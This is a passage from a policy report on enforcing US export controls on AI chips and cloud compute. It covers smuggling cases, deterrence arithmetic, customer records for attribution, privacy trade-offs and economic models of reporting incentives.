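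| Four US and Chinese nationals | Allegedly sent Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand | 2023–2025 | Charges, November 2025 | Less than a year |
| Three people named Zheng, Kelly and English | Allegedly tried to buy 750 servers for about $170 million in the names of Thai companies | May 2023–February 2024 | Charges, spring 2026 | About 2 years |
| Greg Lui, owner of EarthMade Computer | Allegedly smuggled more than $300 million of servers through Malaysia and Singapore | 2023–2024 | Indictment, September 2026 | About 2 years |

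Hsu's case moved quickly. The Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* adds that officials seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash in the wider investigation and took two more businessmen into custody. Lui's alleged smuggling went on much longer before his arrest. *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) reports that, according to the indictment, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies between January and October 2024. Lui and others allegedly submitted false documents that named permitted users and destinations. Agents arrested Lui on October 1, 2026, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

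A long delay before punishment weakens the threat. If a violator discounts the future at 20 percent a year, a $50 million penalty two years away counts as about $35 million today. In the worked case, a 20 percent chance of that penalty would have an expected cost of about $7 million. With the $2 million for getting around the checks, the total would be about $9 million, so a violation worth $10 million would again be profitable. By the time of an arrest, the buyer in China may also have used the chips for two years.

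The maximum sentences are already long. In the case of the four US and Chinese nationals, the Department of Justice (2025) listed up to 20 years for each violation of the export-control law, 10 for smuggling and 20 for money laundering. If Nagin's conclusion holds here, raising these limits would add little deterrence.

In the largest case, prosecutors unsealed an indictment in March 2026 against Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two others connected to the company. The defendants allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order Nvidia AI servers as a front for Chinese buyers. eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers* put the alleged scheme at $2.5 billion. One defendant, Ruei-Tsang Chang, was still a fugitive when the charges became public. Bloomberg Law's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026) reports that Liaw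 pleaded not guilty on April 1. Supermicro has said that it is cooperating with law enforcement.

The Daily Signal reports that, according to the criminal complaint, Supermicro and Nvidia tipped off federal law enforcement about the attempt to smuggle the 750 servers. Nvidia told CRN (*US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*) that the would-be smugglers had failed its checks and that its due diligence "works well". The think tank FDD's *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) draws nearly the opposite lesson from Liaw's case. Both may be right, because a company's checks can catch strangers who place odd orders but are much less likely to catch a founder who, as prosecutors allege, helped arrange the orders.

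Nobody knows what share of violators the government catches, but the charges allow a very rough guess for chips. The schemes attributed to Liaw, Lui and Hsu add up to about $3 billion. In one transaction, Lui allegedly ordered 27 servers for $7.6 million, or about $35,000 per chip if each server held eight. At that price, the 750,000 to a million restricted chips that seem to have reached China would be worth $26 billion to $35 billion, and the charges would cover about a tenth of the trade by value.

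Most of that tenth comes from one unproven case, and prosecutors will probably bring more charges over past smuggling, so the true figure could be quite different. Still, a 10 percent chance of punishment would leave the violation in the worked example profitable. The chance is presumably lower for people who lie to rent chips than for smugglers, though better customer records could raise it.

The departments also reported that monetary penalties in export-control cases of all kinds had risen 18-fold during the Biden administration. A few large settlements could account for most of the increase, so although penalties have become more severe, violators are not necessarily more likely to pay one.

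### The threat to withhold future chips

In its November 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) threatens "future export restrictions" against data centers that already serve Chinese companies and miss their February license deadline. BIS doesn't define these restrictions, but they would presumably make it harder for the operator to buy American chips. They probably deter an operator in Malaysia more than the threat of an American prison does, because BIS can impose them without extraditing anyone or proving a crime to a jury.

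Suppose an operator would earn an extra $20 million by keeping its Chinese customers, and it plans an expansion worth $100 million that needs new American chips. If keeping the customers without a license creates a 30 percent chance of losing the expansion, that risk costs the operator $30 million on average, so it should drop the customers or get a license.

The threat is weaker against an operator that doesn't need more chips or doesn't expect to get any. An operator in Malaysia, for example, already faces the separate license requirement for its country and Nvidia's pause in shipments. If it expects to be refused chips, it has little reason to turn away paying customers. The threat works only if BIS lets operators that follow the rule buy chips.

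Operators also have to worry about what they did before November, because the rule makes assertions about earlier deployments, though Morrison Foerster considers these contestable. Their best defense is BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* adds that BIS had said much the same in several opinions about letting foreigners use software on American servers. Punishing a company for relying on the regulator's own advice would be unfair and probably difficult.

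The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) may still have a case against some of these operators. The 2023 license requirement that it confirmed in May 2026 covers advanced chips "for" companies headquartered in China. If a Malaysian company bought chips and rented all of them to one Chinese developer, BIS could argue that the chips were for that developer from the start. Separate controls require a license for uses connected with military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025, BIS warned foreign data centers that training AI models for Chinese customers could support such uses. An operator who knew a customer was working for Chinese military intelligence can't rely on the old opinions about cloud computing.

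The threat of punishment for past rentals affects what operators do now. An operator that applies for a license will have to tell BIS about its Chinese customers. If BIS considers the earlier service illegal, the application could serve as an admission, so the operator may prefer to drop those customers quietly or hide them better. The May guidance reassured bona fide operators only for the time being, and it pointed companies to the procedure for reporting their own violations. BIS could encourage more operators to disclose past rentals by promising not to penalize the ones they report, though this would also spare operators who knew they were breaking the rules.

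## Building records for later attribution and enforcement

Before anyone can be punished for misusing rented chips, investigators have to work out who did it. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan argued that attribution is a gradual reduction of uncertainty rather than a technical puzzle that is either solved or unsolved. Investigators start with how an attack worked, then consider what sort of operation it belonged to, and finally who was behind it and why. Customer records help answer some of these questions much more than others.

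### From a server to a government

| Step | Records that help | Where the trail often ends |
|---|---|---|
| From the workload to an account | Access logs, network addresses, billing data | The provider has deleted its logs, or the attacker broke into someone else's account |
| From the account to a named person or company | Identity documents, contracts, payment details, phone numbers | The name is false, or belongs to a reseller |
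| From the company to its beneficial owner | Company registries, ownership declarations, loans and deposits | The listed director is a stand-in, or the registry is secret |
| From the owner to a state | Intercepted messages, employment records, the choice of targets | The provider has no such records |

Suppose a hospital discovers that someone broke into its network from a rented server. The hospital's logs show the server's network address and the time of the attack. If the provider has kept its own logs, it can look up which account was using that address at that time. The recorded time has to be accurate because providers reassign addresses. A secret training run is harder to trace because it has no victim to report it, so investigators may have to start with a tip, a strange billing record or the finished model.

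The account file gives investigators a name. If the name belongs to a reseller, they need the reseller's customer file, which may be in another country or may not exist. If it belongs to a company, they have to find out who controls it. Payment records often help more with this than company registries, because a registry may list only a stand-in director, while payments may lead to whoever supplies the money.

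Customer records provide very little evidence of whether a government directed the customer's activity. Investigators usually need intelligence to establish that, though a provider's logs can contain hints, such as a user who works office hours in one time zone and takes the public holidays of a country there.

Each step in attributing an attack adds uncertainty. Suppose investigators have a 95 percent chance of tracing an attack to an account, then a 90 percent chance of finding the company that really used it, a 60 percent chance of finding the company's owner, and a 30 percent chance of showing that a state was responsible. They would identify the owner in about 51 percent of cases and the state in about 15 percent. Better identity checks would improve the odds at the second and third steps but hardly affect the fourth.

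### How long to keep the records, and how to get them

The 2024 proposal would have made providers keep records on foreign customers for two years after an account was closed or last used. American banks must keep identifying information for five years after an account closes, and exporters generally must keep transaction records for five years.

A two-year retention period seems too short for attribution. If a hacker rents a server for one week in January 2027 and the victim discovers the attack in March 2029, the provider may have deleted the customer's file two months earlier. US prosecutors normally have five years to bring charges, so the best evidence could be gone while they still have time to prosecute.

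Investigators also need a legal way to get the records. The Stored Communications Act protects the customer records of companies that offer computing to the public. In its comments on the proposal, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), an American civil-liberties group, described how investigators can obtain them under the Act. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address and means of payment, but the logs of network addresses may require a court order. The FBI can also use a national security letter, which doesn't need a judge's approval, in investigations of international terrorism or foreign spying.

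These powers work well on a provider in Virginia, but when records are held in another country, American investigators usually depend on that country's government or the company's willingness to help.

### How much proof is enough

Intelligence analysts can reach a judgment on incomplete evidence, provided they say how sure they are. The US intelligence community's standards define "likely" as a probability of roughly 55 to 80 percent. That may be enough to warn other hospitals about a group of servers, because a mistaken warning does limited harm.

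The government needs somewhat firmer grounds to put a company on the Entity List. The export regulations require "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee of officials from several departments decides, and it can list a company for what the company might do, which a criminal court can't punish.

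A conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and prosecutors have to show their evidence to the defendant. They may therefore be unable to use intercepted messages that an intelligence agency wants to keep secret. A provider's invoices and access logs are less sensitive, so they can be valuable even if they only confirm what the government already knows.

Rid and Buchanan thought that the effort a government puts into attribution depends on what is politically at stake. The same customer records could therefore be enough for one purpose but not another. A provider that wants its records to support convictions has to document how it verified each identity and show that nobody has altered the logs.

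### What a false name can reveal

A customer who gives a false name still has to supply an email address and a way to pay, and has to log in from a network address. If the same forged passport appears on five accounts, investigators can connect them without knowing who the customer is. If the identity was stolen, they can interview the victim, who may know when and where the thief got the document. If the customer is a shell company, they can contact its incorporation agent and usually a bank.

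Payments can connect accounts held under different names, as in the 2018 US indictment of twelve Russian military intelligence officers. The officers allegedly used fictitious names and hundreds of email accounts, sometimes a new one for each purchase, to rent servers and buy other services. But they allegedly used the same pool of bitcoin to pay for a server in Malaysia and an account with a VPN, a service that hides a user's network address. The server hosted a website that published stolen documents, and someone used the VPN account to log in to the Twitter account of "Guccifer 2.0", who claimed to be a lone hacker.

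Investigators can use false details this way only if the provider keeps them and someone compares them with other records. A provider that accepts a passport but stores only the word "verified" does not have the photograph that might have matched another account.

### Twenty accounts with a 5 percent chance each

Suppose that each account a hacker opens has a 5 percent chance of leaving a usable trace, meaning a piece of evidence that leads investigators closer to the real user. If the accounts are independent, the chance that twenty of them leave at least one trace is

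1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

Repetition helps an investigator, who needs only one mistake by the hacker. Almost the same calculation applies to blocking, but there repetition helps the hacker. If twenty providers each independently refuse a barred customer 95 percent of the time, the chance that at least one accepts, which is all the hacker needs, is also 64 percent.

The calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. A hacker may follow the same routine every time, so that either all the accounts leave a trace or none does. The chance of a trace then stays at 5 percent for any number of accounts. Hackers may also become more careful with experience. But a single trace can be more useful than the formula implies. If all twenty accounts share a payment card, for example, a mistake on one can expose the rest.

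Deleting records too early also reduces the chance of finding a useful trace. If providers have deleted half of the useful traces before anyone looks, each account has a 2.5 percent chance of yielding one, and the chance of finding at least one across twenty accounts falls to 40 percent.

This advantage mostly applies to hackers who keep replacing their accounts. A developer that trains a model under one long contract has only one account, but its payments, support requests and staff logins leave new evidence each month. If each month had an independent 5 percent chance of leaving a usable trace, a year-long contract would have a 46 percent chance of leaving at least one.

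A trace may lead investigators only to another intermediary, not to the user. Some traces will also be misleading, and investigators who collect more records will find more of those too.

### How investigators use bank reports

Banks have sent reports to the US government for decades, and investigators use them. For *Anti-Money Laundering*, the Government Accountability Office (2020), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed staff at six federal law-enforcement agencies. It estimated that 72 percent of these staff had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act in investigations between 2015 and 2018. The criminal investigation branch of the Internal Revenue Service has reported that the main suspect had a related filing in about 87 percent of the cases it recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2022 to 2024.

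The second figure probably overstates how much the reports help. Banks must report large cash transactions even if nothing is suspicious, so a suspect can be named in a report that contributed nothing to the case.

Most individual reports don't help an investigation. In *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), the Government Accountability Office found that law enforcement had accessed only about 5 percent of the cash reports that financial institutions filed between 2014 and 2023. Suspicious activity reports don't seem to be much more useful. For *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, surveyed 19 institutions. Among those that tracked follow-up inquiries from law enforcement, a median of 4 percent of suspicious activity reports led to one. This figure omits some use, since investigators can search the government's database without contacting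 the bank.

Records can still be valuable if few are used, because nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. For example, if a report cost $100 to prepare and one in 25 led to a follow-up, each follow-up would cost $2,500. That is cheap in a serious case but poor value if most follow-ups produce nothing useful, and neither survey establishes how often that happens.

Compute providers would probably file far fewer reports than banks, since few customers rent thousands of chips. Bank records are useful partly because the Treasury holds banks' reports in one searchable database and can send a suspect's name to thousands of financial institutions to ask which of them have dealt with that person. Compute providers have no equivalent of either. If each provider keeps its own files, investigators have to know which one to ask.

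### The Megaspeed investigation

The most detailed recent attempt to reconstruct where chips went and who used them concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-center company under investigation for possible export violations. The case shows how hard this is to do without good customer records.

The allegation began with Megaspeed's sudden growth. The company was founded in 2015 as 7Road International. It took its present name in March 2023, when Huang Le Limited became its owner (Liang 2026, *Megaspeed on US blacklist*). Huang Le is another name of Alice Huang, who ran Megaspeed. By Bloomberg's count, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware through its affiliates by November 2025. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, US Senator Tom Cotton (2025) called Megaspeed a case of chips going to China through shell companies and subsidiaries.

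Megaspeed is accused of helping move chips into China without a license and of renting chips outside China to Chinese companies. These accusations are often confused, but much of the renting may have been legal before November 2026. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and that recent reports about it lack verifiable evidence, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left company in August 2025* (2026).

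Investigators and journalists have used several kinds of records. Singapore's company registry lists Swiftdata as Megaspeed's owner since November 2023 and shows that the two companies have the same sole director. Reporters who visited Swiftdata's registered address found an interior design firm there, according to Liang. There could be an innocent explanation, but a provider checking a customer would want to hear it. Cheong and Liang (2026), in *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*, traced financing between Alibaba and Megaspeed through subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. Megaspeed's financial statements for 2024 listed seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets.

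Nvidia says it banned sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025, but Malaysian trade records show Megaspeed importing at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, worth about $787 million, that November, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg also found that Nvidia's count of the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners was 50,000 too low. Nvidia told US officials that it had visited eight data-center operators to check on the chips, but two of those operators said they had no Megaspeed hardware. These discrepancies show how far a supplier can lose track of its chips, though they don't prove that the chips went to China.

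The largest set of documents came out on December 1, 2026. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. They totaled US$13.3 billion (the headline figure is in Singapore dollars). One entry records a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems from Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. The total combines contracts with deposits and loans, so it shouldn't be read as the value of chips bought. It also includes about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026).

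These documents are good evidence that an Alibaba company was paying for computing power. They don't show who used it, whether Chinese companies logged in remotely, or whether any hardware reached China. Access logs and customer files could answer the first two questions, if Megaspeed's data centers kept them. Bloomberg separately reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data center linked to Alice Huang, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). If that report is right, restricted chips did reach China, but it doesn't establish that Megaspeed sent them.

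Singaporean police faced the same gaps. *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), published by the Ministry of Home Affairs, explains that officers wanted to know whether servers exported to Malaysia had been sent on elsewhere, contrary to declarations made in Singapore. They couldn't rely on those declarations and needed records from the countries where the servers started and ended up. In July 2025, they asked US authorities for help getting information from Supermicro, which had cooperated only to a limited degree. They had received little information after sixteen months and several requests.

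In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offense over the declarations. They also concluded that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. She received a stern warning and is not allowed to return to Singapore. The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, but none of the six has been in Singapore since it began.

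US federal agents inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Huang in June 2025, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, according to The Express Tribune's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List, citing a "significant risk" of involvement in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule does not state that a diversion occurred. Alibaba disputes the listing and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

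The evidence was strong enough for a listing but has not yet produced a conviction. The alleged link to the Chinese state is even less certain. According to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), The Hill reported that US officials had "concluded" that Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset, while Politico reported only that they suspected it. Reuters could not verify her alleged links to the government, and China denies them.

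Adding a company to the Entity List can still help later investigations, because supplying a listed company without a license is a fairly easy violation to define. CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) reports that six of the seven US export enforcement actions in 2026 by then came from Entity List violations. It also warns that buyers keep moving to new intermediaries, so a list that stops growing covers fewer of the companies that matter. Ownership records could help officials recognize when the same people are behind a new company.

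### Conduct the provider can't see

Knowing who rented a server doesn't reveal what they did with it, and the provider usually can't see that either.

This is a much bigger problem for secret training than for a cyberattack, where the victim has evidence of the conduct and the provider only has to supply the customer's name. Billing data can show that a customer rented enough chips to train a large model, but prosecutors would need the customer's own files, a witness or the model itself to prove that it trained one. Records of large rentals are probably most useful for enforcing rules like the November one, under which renting to the wrong company is usually a violation whatever the purpose.

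### Innocent people with stolen names

Criminals who open accounts with stolen identities leave the victims' names in the provider's files. Suppose investigators trace 100 misused accounts, 40 in the user's real name and 60 in a stolen one. If they acted on the name alone, they would accuse 60 innocent people.

They can do better by also checking, for example, whether the payment came from the named person's own bank account. If that were true for 90 percent of the real users and 10 percent of the identity-theft victims, they would be left with 36 real users and 6 victims, so one in seven would still be innocent. That error rate might be acceptable for deciding whom to interview, but it is too high to convict anyone.

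Courts usually demand more evidence than a name on an account to convict someone, but other penalties need less proof. A person who loses access to every American cloud provider because officials had "reasonable grounds" may never get a trial at which to explain that someone stole their passport. A government that uses customer records for such decisions should therefore offer a quick appeal.

### Storing passports

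A provider that keeps thousands of identity documents is an attractive target for thieves. In 2025, the chat platform Discord said that a breach at a contractor might have exposed government ID photos from about 70,000 users, some of whom had sent them to prove their age. The Center for Democracy & Technology argued that the 2024 proposal could create the same danger at cloud companies, and so attract some of the attacks it was meant to prevent. It worried most about journalists and dissidents, whose names and network addresses could put them at risk.

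It recommended that providers promptly destroy the documents Americans use to prove their status, and keep less information about foreigners for a shorter time. Providers could, for example, record the document's number and the result of the check without keeping a copy. A theft would then do less harm, but investigators would lose the forged photographs that help them connect accounts.

Keeping full documents only for the largest customers may be a better compromise. These are usually companies, and there are few enough that a provider can store their files offline. But this approach would do little to identify hackers who rent a few servers, which was the government's purpose in proposing the records. For small customers, payment details and access logs may give investigators most of what they need, but those records can also endanger dissidents.

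### Reports without a subpoena

The Center for Democracy & Technology objected on legal grounds to the other half of the 2024 proposal, which would have made providers report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids companies to give customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant. It has exceptions for emergencies and for customers who consent, but the Center argued that neither applied. It also argued that a rule issued under general emergency powers couldn't override such a specific statute, so providers could not have complied with both.

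The definition of the models was also very broad, covering any model with technical features, still to be specified, that could help with malicious cyber activity, including by generating disinformation. The Center thought almost any large model might qualify, in which case the exception would have effectively cancelled the rule that the government needs legal process.

The objection seems strong against automatic reports but much weaker against keeping records. The Center itself accepted that the record-keeping duties raised no problem under the Act, because the government would still need legal process to see a particular customer's file. Attribution can work within that limit, since investigators usually have a specific attack or suspect to justify a subpoena.

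Egan and Heim's scheme would have more trouble, because it relies on providers to report high-risk customers before anyone has found evidence of a crime. Congress could solve this by creating a new exception to the Act. The proposed Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, might solve part of the problem. But customers who expect their provider to volunteer their records may prefer a foreign one, which would leave investigators with no American company to subpoena.

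## Where the goals support one another and where they conflict

Good customer records help a government identify and punish misusers, so a scheme built for attribution can also deter. In an earlier illustrative case, a violation was no longer worth committing once the chance of punishment passed 16 percent. Suppose investigators look into 30 percent of violations and, as in the chain of attribution described above, find the company's owner in 51 percent of those. If they can punish every owner they find, the chance of punishment is about 15 percent, which is too low to deter the violation. If better ownership checks raise the chance of getting from the company to its owner from 60 to 80 percent, the chance of punishment rises to about 21 percent, which is high enough.

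Attribution can also lead to blocking, though perhaps slowly. Under the Department of Commerce's 2024 proposal, the Secretary could have ordered American providers to refuse a foreign customer with a record of malicious use. But the Secretary would have had to publish the reasons, and providers would have had 180 days to comply, so a hacker who read the announcement would have had that long to move.

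### When better evidence weakens deterrence

More evidence doesn't always increase deterrence. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020), which is mainly about cyberwarfare, models a government that faces several possible attackers and can't be sure which of them is responsible for an attack.

In the model, one attacker at a time may get an opportunity to attack. The government then sees evidence that may point to the right attacker, the wrong one or nobody. It may also see signs of an attack when there was none. It benefits from punishing a guilty attacker but pays a price for punishing an innocent one, so it punishes a suspect only if

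β > 1 − y

Here β is the probability that the suspect is guilty, given the evidence, and y is the benefit of punishing relative to the extra harm of punishing the wrong party. If y is 0.25, the government has to be more than 75 percent sure of the suspect's guilt before it punishes. An attacker compares the gain from attacking with only the increase in its risk of punishment, because the government might punish it by mistake even if it doesn't attack.

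In this model, if one attacker becomes more aggressive, the government suspects it more after every attack and suspects the others less. The others then have less to fear, so they attack more too. Wolitzky told MIT News that North Korea and Iran could attack with impunity if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China.

In the model by Baliga and colleagues, some improvements in evidence always strengthen deterrence, such as reducing false alarms and detecting more attacks whose source is certain. But two other kinds of improvement can backfire.

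One is finding stronger proof in cases where the government was already willing to punish. The paper's example is about North Korean hackers, but the same numbers can describe a barred customer. Suppose a suspicious payment appears in 75 percent of cases with a violation and 25 percent of cases without a violation. The customer would gain a third as much from a violation as it would lose from punishment, and the government punishes only if it is at least 50 percent sure that the customer broke the rules. The customer then breaks the rules at a quarter of its opportunities, and the government punishes it after two-thirds of the suspicious payments it sees. If violations were rarer, most suspicious payments would be innocent and the government would stop punishing. If violations were more common, the government would punish after every suspicious payment, and the customer would stop breaking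 the rules.

Now suppose investigators learn to recover, in 25 percent of violations, a document that proves guilt. The suspicious payment then appears without the document in only 50 percent of violations, but still in 25 percent of innocent cases, so the payment alone is weaker evidence than before. Officials who have only the payment may reason that they would probably have found the document if the customer were guilty. They now punish in a third of these cases instead of two-thirds. They always punish when they have the document, but a 25 percent risk isn't enough to deter this customer. The customer's rate of violations rises from 25 to 33 percent.

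Detecting more attacks can also backfire if the defender can't tell who was responsible. In a hypothetical example, Iran fails to detect a third of Israeli attacks. Israel attacks at 80 percent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 percent. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the newly detected ones look as if they might be Saudi. Iran can no longer trust evidence that points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating against the Saudis, who then attack more often. That makes evidence against Israel less reliable too. In the end Iran never retaliates, and both countries attack at every opportunity.

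### How well the model fits rented chips

Several of the model's assumptions fit compute well. Officials have imperfect evidence about who used rented chips, and they face political or legal consequences if they punish an innocent company. Determined customers probably also know roughly how good the evidence is. A tool that flags suspicious workloads at resellers without identifying the end users could therefore have the second problem, though probably less severely than in the Iranian example.

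But barred customers mostly hide among honest ones, so false alarms are likely to matter more than mistaking one guilty party for another. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps. When a provider verifies the owners of additional honest companies, the companies whose owners remain unverified look more suspicious.

The model also assumes that the government can punish anyone it identifies. This is roughly true of a broker in Texas but not of a developer in Beijing, whom better attribution may hardly deter. Officials in the model weigh each case individually, which resembles Entity List decisions more than criminal trials, where the standard of proof is fixed. Even in a trial, though, a defense lawyer could point to the absence of a document that investigators usually find.

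Better evidence can still be worth having, because a government can use it to help victims or to avoid punishing innocent people, and these benefits may outweigh a small loss of deterrence. The government can also limit that loss by committing in advance to how it will respond, for example by publishing penalty rules. Baliga and colleagues found that such a commitment makes every attacker less aggressive, but that the best policy may punish less often when the evidence is especially ambiguous. The best policy also concentrates on the attackers who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. For compute, that suggests putting pressure on brokers and data-center operators within reach of American courts or suppliers.

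### Whether to refuse a suspect or watch it

Whether a provider should refuse a suspicious customer or accept and monitor it depends on how much investigators could learn and how much harm the customer could do.

Suppose that watching a customer for a month has a 25 percent chance of revealing who controls it, and that the government values this information at $8 million. The customer also has a 5 percent chance of causing $20 million of damage during that month. The expected benefit is $2 million and the expected damage is $1 million, so watching seems better than refusing the customer. The case for watching is stronger if a refused customer has a 65 percent chance of finding another provider, as in the earlier example of ten applications, because refusal would then prevent only about $350,000 of the expected damage.

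If the possible damage were $1 billion, the expected damage would be $50 million. A refusal would prevent $17.5 million of it, far more than the information is worth. The government should then refuse the customer even though the refusal will probably fail.

The time available to investigate depends on the kind of misuse. A hacker may do all the damage in the first hour, before anyone has learned anything. A model that takes six months to train is usually less dangerous after one month of training than when it is finished, so investigators have more time.

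The 2024 proposal left much of this choice to providers. They would have had to explain in written procedures when they would refuse a customer they couldn't identify, when they would close an account, and on what terms a customer could use an account while checks continued. The Department of Commerce gave restricted permissions and closer monitoring as examples of such terms. So a provider can supply a few chips and learn more about the customer before it supplies the rest.

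A provider doesn't know whether the police are already investigating a customer, so it may ruin a case by closing the account. American banks have the same problem, and law-enforcement agencies can ask them in writing to keep a suspicious account open, though the banks don't have to agree. Compute providers would need a similar procedure, with legal protection for those that agree. Otherwise, a provider that knowingly served a barred company at an investigator's request might be breaking the export rules.

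### Refused customers and providers without records

Strict refusal can also weaken attribution by pushing customers to providers that keep no records. Suppose 100 suspicious customers apply to American providers, and three-quarters of those refused find a foreign provider that keeps no records. If the American providers refuse 20, five get no computing power, 15 become untraceable, and 80 remain on file. If they refuse 80, 20 get no computing power, 60 become untraceable, and only 20 remain on file. The stricter policy keeps 15 more customers from getting computing power but makes 45 more untraceable.

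Honest customers may leave too. Some companies told the Department of Commerce in 2021 that the mere threat of orders against foreign accounts would send business to foreign providers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group for cloud, hosting and domain-name companies, made a similar objection to the full proposal. The companies and the trade group have an interest in lighter rules, and nobody seems to have measured how many customers would leave.

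Feldgoise and Dohmen, two researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, took displacement seriously but still wanted the government to go ahead with customer identification, which they called an important step "despite its limitations." They recommended delaying the proposed reports on AI training until allies had adopted complementary rules. They argued that if only American providers had to file these reports, both good and bad developers would have a reason to go elsewhere. They also wanted the government to explain more clearly what risk it hoped to address by monitoring AI models.

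It makes sense to treat the two requirements differently. An honest company loses little by showing its incorporation papers. The training reports would have told the US government how much computation a developer planned to use, when training would start and finish, and how the developer protected its model weights. They would also have covered certain security breaches from the previous four years. An honest French developer might still prefer a provider that didn't have to report this information.

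But allies may take years to agree, and developers could train many models in the meantime. Feldgoise and Dohmen also acknowledged that having only American providers identify their customers would not achieve the broader goal of keeping malicious users off cloud services worldwide, so the part they supported has the same weakness to a lesser degree.

Displacement is probably a smaller problem for large clusters than for ordinary servers. Many foreign data centers need American chips, so the November 2026 rule can reach them without their governments having to act first. But a hacker who needs only one ordinary server can choose a provider that doesn't depend on American chips.

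### How heavy penalties can bury useful reports

If a provider can be punished for missing a customer who misuses its compute but not for reporting an innocent one, its safest policy is to report nearly everyone. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Előd Takáts, 2006) models this problem for banks that report suspected money laundering.

In the model, a bank can pay to investigate a transaction, which gives it an imperfect indication of whether the transaction is criminal. It then decides whether to file a report. The government sees whether the bank filed, but not what the bank learned, and uses the presence or absence of a report to decide how hard to investigate. If the government later proves money laundering that the bank didn't report, it fines the bank.

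After investigating, the bank files a report if

βIF > c

Here β is the chance that the transaction is criminal, I is the chance that the government will discover this without a report, F is the fine, and c is the cost of reporting. To apply this to compute, suppose a report costs a provider $1,000 and the government discovers half of the barred customers that providers fail to report. With a $500,000 fine, the provider reports any customer with more than a 1 in 250 chance of being barred. A $50 million fine lowers that threshold to 1 in 25,000, and almost all customers could exceed it.

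If the bank reports everything, the government can no longer use the reports to tell which transactions are suspicious. Prosecutions in the model therefore rise with the fine at first, then fall back to the level they would have reached with no reports. A fine that is too low also fails, because the bank saves money by not investigating.

Sometimes no fine works. If reports are very cheap compared with investigations, any fine large enough to make the bank investigate will also make it report everything. Takáts showed that a suitable fine exists only if

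m ≤ c(1 − α)(2δ − 1) / (1 − δ)

where m is the cost of investigating, α is the share of transactions that are criminal, and δ is the accuracy of what the bank learns. If 1 percent of customers were barred and investigations were 90 percent accurate, an investigation could cost at most about eight times as much as a report. One remedy is to charge for each report, which gives the bank a reason not to file useless ones. Another is to lower the fine.

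Takáts also argued that fines on banks should fall as money laundering becomes more harmful, because the government will investigate more, which already raises the bank's risk of a fine. The usual advice on deterring criminals is nearly the opposite. But the bank in the model is an honest informant, so a larger fine changes only what it reports and doesn't prevent a crime.

US data from the time fit the model but don't prove it. Fines by the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004, and the number of suspicious activity reports grew rapidly. The bureau complained that banks were filing reports to protect themselves, whether or not the conduct was suspicious. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined, but prosecutors might have brought fewer cases for other reasons, such as a shift of attention to terrorism after 2001.

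Evidence from Italy, however, suggests that stricter enforcement can produce more useful information, at least where fear hasn't already led banks to report everything. *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019) compared banks before and after inspections. Inspected banks filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with some kind of intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports.

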